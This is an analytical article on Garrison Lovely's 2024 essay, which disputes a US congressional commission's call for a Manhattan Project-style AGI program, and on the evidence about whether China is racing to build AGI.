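# Garrison Lovely's "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race" (2024)

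## The commission's call for an AGI program and the case for racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on his site Obsolete on November 19, 2024. The same day, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing to build AGI. Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of such a race and found none. He wrote the essay to warn that talking about a race could start one.

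The "China hawks" of the title see China as a dangerous rival and want the United States to confront or outcompete it. Many of them use "race framing", which means describing AI development as a contest between the two countries that one side must win. This framing was already present in Washington in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, an earlier advisory body under former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". The commission asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it shaped both later policy and the choice of people who carried it out.

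### The commission and its report

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. According to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of its 12 members, who serve two-year terms. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. He said it approved the opening to China but wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch.

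The commission can only advise. It has no budget to carry out its ideas and no power to make Congress adopt them, though lawmakers have taken up some of them. Kuiken credits it with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. Tong's Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, described the commission as "known for its hawkish policy proposals". Its members see their job as looking beyond immediate crises to future problems, and they say they hold themselves to a standard of proof. Leland Miller, another commissioner, told ChinaTalk that staff often push back on members' ideas with "No, I don't think you can base that on evidence."

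Robin Cleveland and Reva Price, who led the commission in 2024, described its work that year in the letter that opens the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners held six public hearings, one of them on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses. They also took briefings, some classified, from executive agencies, the intelligence community and foreign officials, and put what they could not publish in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore cannot see everything the commissioners saw. Cleveland and Price's examples of briefing topics include Hong Kong's new security law and China's overhead surveillance but not AI, though they did not present the list as complete.

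All 12 members voted for the report. Each party's leaders pick half of the commission, so appointees of both parties backed the AGI program, although they voted on the whole report and its 32 recommendations at once.

### The recommendation

The commissioners marked ten of the 32 recommendations as the most important and put AGI first. They asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

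The two halves of that definition describe different systems. An AI that did every kind of mental work about as well as a competent person would meet the first half but not the second. The second half is close to what most writers call superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Lovely complained in Obsolete that, taking the definition as written, it is unclear what achieving the goal would mean. He has a point, since a program created to achieve a goal needs a clear definition of success.

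Part of the trouble is the term AGI itself. The research organisation METR's *AGI* notes that definitions vary and gives the common usage as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human-level ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition from discussions of international security required that the system be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* adds that no universally accepted test exists, so claims to have reached AGI are hard to verify. The commission has nonetheless kept its definition, which its analyst Luong (2026) repeated unchanged in *Two Loops* in March 2026.

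The commission recommends that Congress take two steps. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress approves much federal spending one year at a time, so companies can't be sure the government will keep paying for anything that takes several years to build. With multiyear authority, an agency could commit to buying computing power or model development well into the future, and a company could use that commitment to raise money and start construction.

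The second is to have the secretary of defence give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the US government uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A supplier must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. If the rating covered chips or electrical transformers, a contractor on the AGI program would receive them before a private customer who had ordered earlier. The commissioners did not list the items, so the rating could cover a few components or a large part of the data-centre supply chain.

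They also didn't specify a budget, a lead agency or a date. Kuiken later told Axios that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, suggested to Tong that faster permits for data centres might be one way for government and industry to work together, because energy infrastructure is a bottleneck in training large models.

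The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort, shared between government and industry, that produced the first atomic bombs. The comparison suggests a single goal, a national emergency, secrecy, and a weapon at the end. The recommendation calls for contracts, money and priority status, and has very little else in common with that picture. The commissioners did not propose that the government take over the AI laboratories or classify their research. Kuiken grouped the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon program as cases in which the government had hired industry to reach an objective. But the name matters, because foreign governments and American companies will read it as a statement of intent. Even Chessen and Martell (2025), who want the United States to lead in AGI, called the model too narrow in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* and preferred Apollo,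 which they saw as an effort of the whole society.

### What the commissioners found about AI

The AI findings are in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The commissioners compared the two countries on advanced chips, computing power (compute), models and data. They judged that the United States led in most of these and that China was having "mixed success".

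The commissioners cited an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and Huawei was selling an AI chip that it compared to an older Nvidia model. The commissioners still thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own and with current technology.

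Computing power depends on access to chips. OpenAI, Google and Meta were building clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia processors, a scale that two analysts quoted in the chapter thought "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. In cloud computing, which lets customers rent processing power remotely, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world market, while China's three largest providers held about 8 percent. The commissioners saw a loophole because Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips were renting time on them through cloud services, which US export controls did not clearly cover.

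For models, the commissioners relied mostly on people in the industry. More than a dozen insiders and engineers had told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind American ones. In April, Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. By June, some analysts held that two Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4, had matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures. But GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so a match in June 2024 still implies a lag of more than a year. The commissioners also thought that censorship could hold Chinese developers back, since a company had to test its model on at least 20,000 questions to show that it gave politically "safe" answers.

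Data was the most even of the four. China had an edge in volume, helped by its surveillance of public spaces, while the United States had an edge in quality and diversity. The trend in talent favoured China. The share of the world's most elite AI researchers working there rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent.

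These judgements date from October 2024 at the latest. In March 2026 Luong wrote that the best American models were only "a step ahead" on key benchmarks and that the gap had narrowed dramatically during 2025. But the commissioners had evidence of an American lead in almost everything that mattered for building large models. They based the urgency on a different premise, stated in the chapter's abstract, that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will shift the balance of power in its favour. They did not explain in the chapter why AGI should be such a technology. The explanations come from commissioners' public statements and from writers outside the commission.

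### The case for racing

Helberg made the boldest claim, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that "it's critical that we take them extremely seriously". He also argued from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Reuters identified him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. Palantir sells data and AI software to the military and intelligence agencies, and could expect to gain from a large government AI program. Helberg cited no evidence in the story for his claim about China, and his word alone is weak support for it, though his connection to Palantir does not make him wrong.

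Kuiken, a former Senate aide, argued differently, and his argument matters more because the AGI program was his idea, as he told Axios in February 2025. He gave the interview with Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official for Asia who was then vice chair, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with a strong model. Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. At a hearing on the report a few months earlier, he had said that if the Chinese government got there first, the United States would face a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024).

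When Axios asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That preference leaves open whether either government could control AGI. Schriver, asked whether racing called for stronger regulation, said that the Trump administration was not entirely opposed to rules and that he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

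Kuiken did not claim to have proof of a Chinese AGI program. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said at a think-tank event in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and "we should assume that at all times".

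This is a precautionary argument. If the United States races and China turns out not to be racing, Americans will have spent a great deal of money on technology they may have wanted anyway. If China is racing and the United States waits for proof, the loss may be permanent. By this reasoning, racing makes sense whenever the chance of a serious Chinese effort, multiplied by the loss from coming second, is greater than the cost of the program, so even a small chance is enough if the loss is large enough. The lack of evidence that troubled Lovely therefore defeats Helberg's claim as it stood but weakens Kuiken's much less.

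Kuiken's argument also has weak points. He treats the first mistake as merely expensive, which is wrong if an American crash program would provoke a Chinese one or push both countries to neglect safety. Someone who always assumes that China's best work is hidden also can't find out that it isn't. And the argument depends heavily on the word "perpetual". In most technologies, the country that comes second catches up later, so advocates of racing have to show why AGI would be different.

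Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had tried to show exactly that in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence soon after AGI, and argues that whoever has it will in effect command billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, and can fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. A lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals is called a decisive strategic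 advantage. He argues that a dictatorship that gained one could also make its rule at home permanent, with robotic police and soldiers that never mutiny.

He then argues that China could compete. It could already make good enough chips, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips will. China could steal the algorithms it lacked, because security at American laboratories was so poor.

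He argues that safety is a reason to race, because a country with a two-year lead can spend six months of it making sure that its systems are under control, while a two-month lead leaves no time to pause. He dismisses a treaty between equals as unstable, since either side could win everything by breaking it, and would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

Much of this argument depends on how quickly superintelligence would produce a military advantage. The coalition in the Gulf War had already built and deployed decades' worth of equipment, while a country with new superintelligence would still have to turn designs into factories and weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down but argues that the advantage would still be decisive. If he is wrong, a country could recover from coming second, and the precautionary case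 for racing is weaker. He also gave top priority to securing the laboratories, which the commissioners left out of their AGI recommendation. By his reasoning, a program that sped up research without securing it would speed up China's progress too, because China could steal the results.

Like Kuiken, he did not say that China was already racing. He wrote of what would follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", but still advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He expected China to recognise the importance of AGI as AI began to automate software engineering and companies built trillion-dollar data centres. If that is right, American restraint would do little to prevent such an effort, but Lovely feared that the hawks themselves would provoke it.

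## What the essay argues, checked against the report

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who used to work for the consulting firm McKinsey. *Garrison Lovely*, his author page at the publisher OR Books, lists cover stories for The Nation and Jacobin and articles in the New York Times, Nature and Foreign Policy. Obsolete is his newsletter on the economics and geopolitics of AI. He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. LessWrong's topic page *AI Racing* shows 144 points and 44 comments for the essay. In one of those comments, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asked what a country would do after winning such a race. Lovely copied the comment to the end of his essay, and within a week Larks (2024) reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Gwern on creating your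 own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

When the essay appeared, Lovely was writing a book, *Obsolete*. Library Supply, a bookseller, listed it as a 200-page paperback due in November 2025, with the subtitle "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence". The book came out late. Its final subtitle, given in Lovely's announcement, *Help me launch Obsolete*, is "The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace You", which describes a race between companies rather than countries. Lovely also wrote there that copies ordered from the publisher would arrive in May. Porchlight Books lists the book at 384 pages, with a publication date of September 29, 2026. The reviewer in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) found that Lovely treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy.

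### The missing evidence

Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. His finding holds for the chapter on emerging technologies, where the term appears in the recommendation near the front but not in the roughly 26 pages on AI that follow or in the closing pages on what the competition means for the United States.

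Those 26 pages do contain plenty about Chinese ambition. The USCC commissioners described AlphaGo's defeat of China's top Go player in May 2017 as a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese commentators. Two months after the Google program's win, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries. Government departments set a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. At least 16 local governments were handing out coupons for cheap processing time at state-run data centres.

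The military evidence is older and concerns narrower systems. The commissioners cited a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found 119 that directly concerned AI. Of these, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and 4 percent for command and control. The commissioners warned that the sample was small and predated ChatGPT. They also described a language model that a state institute had built on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. It takes its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, which makes it far from AGI.

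The commissioners had evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that it had made AGI a national goal. Nothing in the chapter supports what Helberg told Reuters.

Lovely wrote in Obsolete, "I'm not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI," and asked why the report didn't include solid evidence if Helberg had any. In the LessWrong comments, where he posts as garrison, he also distinguished China as a country from Chinese companies. He wrote that the companies might well be copying American firms that are openly trying to build AGI, without the country racing towards it.

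Given that distinction, Helberg could have defended a weaker claim. By June 2024, about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. If bigger and better language models lead to AGI, those companies were moving towards it whether or not the government had ordered them to. "Racing" is also a loose word. LessWrong's topic page defines AI racing by incentives, with each side having reason to push ahead even if everyone would be better off if nobody did. Two countries could be in such a race without either having an AGI program. But Helberg spoke of China while supporting a government program, so most readers would have understood him to mean a government effort.

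The commission also had a classified annex, which could contain evidence of a Chinese program. Lovely does not discuss this possibility. It matters less for the essay than for his later reply to a critic, posted as garrison, in which he called the commission's failure to find evidence "pretty convincing evidence in itself". How convincing it is depends on how likely the commissioners were to publish evidence if a program existed, and secrecy could make that less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance of such a program. If the commissioners would have had evidence to publish 60 percent of the time, finding none should lower the reader's estimate to about 15 percent. If secrecy cuts that 60 percent to 20, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

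There is little sign that the annex holds anything of the kind. The commissioners based their technology chapter on a public hearing in February 2024, talks with experts and open sources. They could have said that classified material supported their view without revealing it, but they did not. Kuiken also advised assuming that China could surprise Americans, which would be odd advice from someone who had seen proof. The annex is a reason not to treat the omission from the report as decisive, but it does not positively support Helberg.

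### The 2017 plan

Lovely first looked for China's actual intentions in the State Council's July 2017 plan, the source of the often-quoted goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American hawks rely on the same document, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release. Lovely read the plan as ordinary industrial policy, and his main evidence was a sum of money.

The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's dollars. He compared this with 2030 forecasts from the data company Statista of $827 billion for the world AI market, $224 billion for the American market and $155 billion for the Chinese market. On these figures, China's target was slightly above the forecast for its market and "would actually fall short of global dominance".

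Lovely's conversion of the target to dollars is doubtful. OpenGov Asia put 1 trillion yuan at $150 billion in late 2017, and Lovely seems to have adjusted that figure for American inflation since then. But the State Council set its target in yuan and did not say that it would rise with prices. At the commissioners' rate of 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the target is $138 billion, about a sixth of the forecast world market. Lovely's figure was 23 percent above Statista's forecast for China, while the corrected one is 11 percent below it, so his mistake made his own case look weaker than it was.

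He also left out the plan's much larger target for related industries. The trillion yuan covers only the "core" AI industry, according to DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), which shows a related-industries target alongside each core target. The OECD's summary of the plan, *National New Generation AI Plan*, gives the same pair for 2030.

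| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) | over 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan ($55 billion) | over 5 trillion yuan ($690 billion) |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan ($1.4 trillion) |

*Dollar figures at 7.25 yuan to the dollar.*

The 2030 figure for related industries is well above Statista's forecast for the entire world AI market, but the two can't be compared directly because they count different things. The full value of a car with AI software might count towards a related industry, while a forecast of the AI market might include only the software. The core target is also unclear, because the translators wrote of the industry's "scale", which Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) took to mean annual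 revenue. If that is right, comparing the core target with a market forecast makes sense, but Lovely's conclusion about dominance still depends on using only this smaller target.

China has since passed its target for the core AI industry. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) quotes the industry minister, Li Lecheng, as saying the industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target and more than the 2030 target. Officials may have widened what they count as core. Still, China reached the number through factory software, chatbots and some 6,200 companies, so hitting it did not require AGI, and Lovely was right that the target looks like normal industrial growth.

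Revenue targets are a poor guide to whether a government wants AGI, though, since it could set them and want AGI too. The wording of the plan is more useful, and it is more mixed than Lovely's account. In the opening paragraph, the State Council said it wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. It called AI a new focus of international competition, wanted it to strengthen national defence, and asked for military and civilian researchers to share their work. By 2030, China was to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. The plan's long list of research topics includes combining human and machine intelligence so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

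That line is the closest the plan comes to AGI, but the resemblance is weak. It is about people and machines working together, and it appears among aims for machine vision, drone swarms and quantum computing, with no budget, deadline or lead laboratory. Companies were to lead commercial development, and the State Council wanted AI to help with pensions, health care and the courts. It also asked for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and Lovely quoted its aim of having more comprehensive AI laws by 2030. Overall, the plan is industrial policy with a large security component. The commissioners worried about first-mover advantages, but they gave the plan only one sentence and didn't quote what the State Council had said about those advantages.

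On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who welcomed the essay objected that the State Council's 2017 plan, a public document, could reveal almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because governments and companies everywhere had since changed their minds about AI. If China had decided to race, the reader thought, it had probably decided recently. Lovely, posting as garrison, conceded that the plan was not the best way to understand China's intentions and pointed to the newer sources in his essay. The objection is sound, since the plan was written more than five years before ChatGPT, when few governments had a view on AGI. But it applies equally to hawks who quote the plan's 2030 goal as proof of a race.

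### What Chinese leaders had said more recently

Lovely's newer evidence is thin. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima a few days before the essay came out. According to Obsolete, Xi reportedly asked for "more dialogue and cooperation" and spoke of AI as a global challenge like climate change. In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party released a document on its priorities. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it "the clearest indication we've seen" that worries about AI safety had reached the party's top leaders, and he thought they intended to act on those worries. Sheehan had written earlier that Beijing was ahead of others in regulating AI, and Lovely noted that Anthropic's policy chief had acknowledged this.

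Lovely told readers to treat all this with caution, since leaders have reason to exaggerate how cooperative they are. The commissioners would have agreed. They described similar Chinese steps, including attendance at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and closed-door talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, as "surface-level engagement". China had committed itself to much less on military uses. It did not support an American-led declaration on responsible military AI in November 2023. When an American official asked in May 2024 for a clear commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons, Chinese officials gave no public answer.

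Regulation is also an uncertain sign of concern about advanced AI. The rules the commissioners described hold companies responsible for what their chatbots produce and require each company to submit thousands of questions its model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. A government can impose rules like these, and slow developers down, without fearing a loss of control over AI. Sheehan's reading of the July document is better evidence, because he knows the field and was writing specifically about safety. His reading suggests that the leadership had noticed the risks, but leaders can see the risks of a technology and still decide to build it, as many American AI executives have.

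Lovely concluded from this that "only one superpower" had a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to superintelligent AI, with no plan to control it, "and it's not China." As a claim about public documents in November 2024, this fits everything he and the commissioners cited. But the comparison is uneven, because the commission can only advise Congress, whereas China's State Council sets policy. By Lovely's own distinction between a country and its companies, the United States was not racing towards AGI either, although its companies were and the 12 commissioners wanted the country to join them.

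### The commission's errors, and Lovely's

Lovely then pointed to mistakes that he thought showed the commissioners didn't know enough about AI. The report does contain these mistakes. The commissioners wrote of "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and at its launch it ran on a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely says "ChatGPT-3" appears multiple times in the report, but it appears once in the AI part of the technology chapter. The commissioners also compared Chinese models with "ChatGPT" as if it were one model. This makes the comparisons unclear, because the chatbot gave much better answers once it ran on GPT-4.

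The commissioners also wrote that "OpenAI, a closed model, cut off China's access to its services". OpenAI is a company, not a model, but their point still holds. A company can shut out users in China if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They also wrote that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which is nonsense. Lovely took it for a garbled definition from McKinsey. In a footnote nine pages later, the commissioners give McKinsey's definition almost correctly, as algorithms that can create new content, so someone on the staff understood the idea but nobody compared the two passages.

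The report contains at least one more error of this sort, which Lovely did not mention. The commissioners counted 33, 28 and 22 clusters of data centres that China's three largest cloud providers run abroad, but gave the total as 81 instead of 83.

The forum critic thought this part of the essay was beside the point or even harmful, arguing that people can know very little about how AI works and still grasp that AGI would matter enormously, and that nitpicking their mistakes turns a discussion into a fight. Garrison answered that the basic factual errors and incoherent sentences showed "a sloppiness that should affect how seriously the report should be taken". He wrote that a commission asking for an AI arms race should be able to find one person to read a draft who knew that ChatGPT-3 doesn't exist.

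Both have a point, and some of the errors matter more than others. A wrong product name reflects on the editing, but it isn't evidence about whether China is racing. The slips also don't affect the chapter's estimates of chips, cloud services and talent, which mostly came from outside specialists. The contradictory definition of AGI is more serious, because the commissioners were asking Congress to fund a program to meet it. No other error on Lovely's list bears directly on that request, and he rightly called this one the most telling.

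His own essay also has mistakes. He wrote that the report had 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has 626. The correct number strengthens his complaint that such a long and heavily sourced report contained no evidence of a race to AGI. Leaving out the 10 trillion yuan for related industries was more serious, because it affected a conclusion. By the standard he applied to the commissioners, an outside reader should have caught both. He had published within hours and, under the name garrison, explained that unsupported claims with large stakes need a quick answer. He admitted that speed was in tension with thorough research and promised more interviews, especially with people more hawkish on China.

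### The missile gap

Lovely wrote "We've seen this all before" at the end of the essay, referring to the missile gap. In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. By his account in Obsolete, the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

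The two cases are alike in some ways. In both, people with official standing made an alarming claim about a secretive rival, and the public could not check it. Reuters printed Helberg's sentence without challenging it, and Lovely expected far more people to read that short story than the report. The United States was also ahead both times in what could be counted, with more missiles in 1960 and a lead in advanced chips and the data centres that use them in 2024.

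But the hawks of the 1950s wrongly thought the Soviet Union had more missiles than America, and a better count settled the matter. The commissioners said openly, and roughly correctly, that America led in most of the ingredients of AI. Helberg's claim was about China's intention, which is much harder to verify. A program large enough to build AGI would probably need enough chips and electricity for outsiders to notice, so evidence could accumulate, but no single discovery is likely to end the argument as the missile count did. The Soviet Union was also undeniably building missiles, and the mistake was about how many and how fast, whereas the AGI dispute is about whether China has a national program at all.

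Lovely knew that new intelligence had refuted the missile gap. In November 2024 nothing had refuted Helberg's claim, though he had offered no evidence for it. Lovely wrote that in such episodes "contrary intelligence is buried or ignored", but he named no buried intelligence on Chinese AGI. The missile gap is a good reason to ask for proof before a build-up, but it doesn't show that Helberg's claim is false.

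He thought some of the parallels were "a little too on the nose". The week before, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's new chief lobbyist, had argued at a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap". OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and would benefit if the government helped build it, so Lehane had a reason to choose a phrase with that history. If he meant that China had more compute, the commissioners contradicted him in their report days later. China's industry ministry had also ranked China second to the United States in compute in October 2023.

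## Whether China is racing to build AGI

The claim that China is racing to build AGI can mean that Chinese companies want to build it, that Chinese models are close behind American ones, or that the Chinese state is running a crash program to build it first. People often use evidence for one of these claims to argue for another. For example, it is easy to mistake a strong model from a Chinese start-up for proof that the government is running a crash program.

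Besides separating China from its companies, Lovely distinguished in Obsolete between wanting to lead the world in AI and deliberately trying to build AGI. A government can want to lead in AI to improve its factories and army without believing that AGI is near.

Founders' statements and the research they fund are evidence of whether companies want AGI. Test scores and release dates show how close the models are. A state crash program would show up mainly in how the government allocates scarce resources. The Manhattan Project had one general in charge and priority access to materials. A Chinese version would presumably gather chips into a few very large clusters, assign them to a few chosen laboratories and set a deadline.

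### What Hsu heard in Shanghai and Beijing

In a comment on the essay, Gwern wrote that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project" and "there is no race." The comment relied on Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent three weeks in China and described the trip on his podcast, Manifold. In Gwern's summary, Chinese scientists avoid daring research but do excellent follow-up work once the government gives them a clear target. China's leaders cared more about chips, Taiwan and demographics than about AGI, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without their explicit backing.

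Gwern expected China to act as a fast follower, letting others make a breakthrough and then copying it quickly and cheaply. The Chinese would make the money from a breakthrough credited to the Americans, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

Hsu's own remarks about AI were less dismissive. The "quiet confidence" he found in China, which Gwern interpreted as apathy, was confidence that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise. The people he met thought that China would get the AI training it needed and would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He said there were national plans to build and power data centres and to make their chips domestically. He acknowledged that China might not fully catch up and might wait years for the most advanced chipmaking machines.

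Gwern also exaggerated Hsu's comments about science. Hsu was complaining about "mafia"-like behaviour in academic careers, especially in theoretical physics, and he added that Western universities were becoming similar. He saw no such obstacle in applied science. Hsu wrote in a later clarification that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI, although few people at the top of the government expect either doom or a technological singularity.

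Hsu therefore supports part of Gwern's conclusion, since he described a plan to keep up rather than a crash program to build AGI first. But he gives no support to the idea that China was moving slowly and not investing. His evidence is also limited. He was reporting the mood among investors, technologists and academics, who might not know about a secret program. He left most of them unnamed and kept much of what he heard confidential.

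### What the companies want

On November 20, 2024, the day after Lovely's essay appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first model of this kind, ten weeks earlier. Gwern had thought China was content to catch up "a few years later". DeepSeek released the finished R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download it.

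DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "Our destination is AGI," one of several such statements collected in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a sceptic. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as the company's ultimate goal. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team met at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit in Beijing, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

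Some of this is salesmanship. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, opened *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* by describing a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, where the term is a joke about hype. Other executives are openly doubtful. Baidu's Robin Li said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI", and the start-up 01.AI has backed away from building foundation models. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should use AI on practical problems and leave AGI to the Americans.

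The executives who do want AGI don't all mean the same thing by it. Wu's version would perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities, well short of the USCC commissioners' definition. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, found that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body, because they think a system will reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. Many American laboratories are betting instead on recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor.

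Qian adds that this difference in language can mislead outsiders. The Chinese company MiniMax, which its peers see as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", though both are doing much of what American laboratories mean by it.

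Several leading Chinese companies seem to be trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the most convincing source, because its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, provides all its funding and he therefore has no outside investors to impress. Lovely had already suspected this of the companies, so the evidence doesn't count against his argument.

### How far behind the models are

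In 2024 the commissioners relied on industry insiders who thought Chinese models were at least a year behind. By the end of 2026 the gap was down to months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3.

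Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in that analysis was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

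All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed, the estimates would overstate China's lag. They are more likely to understate it, because they leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

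Even so, Chinese models are close behind. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index. Only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher, as Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

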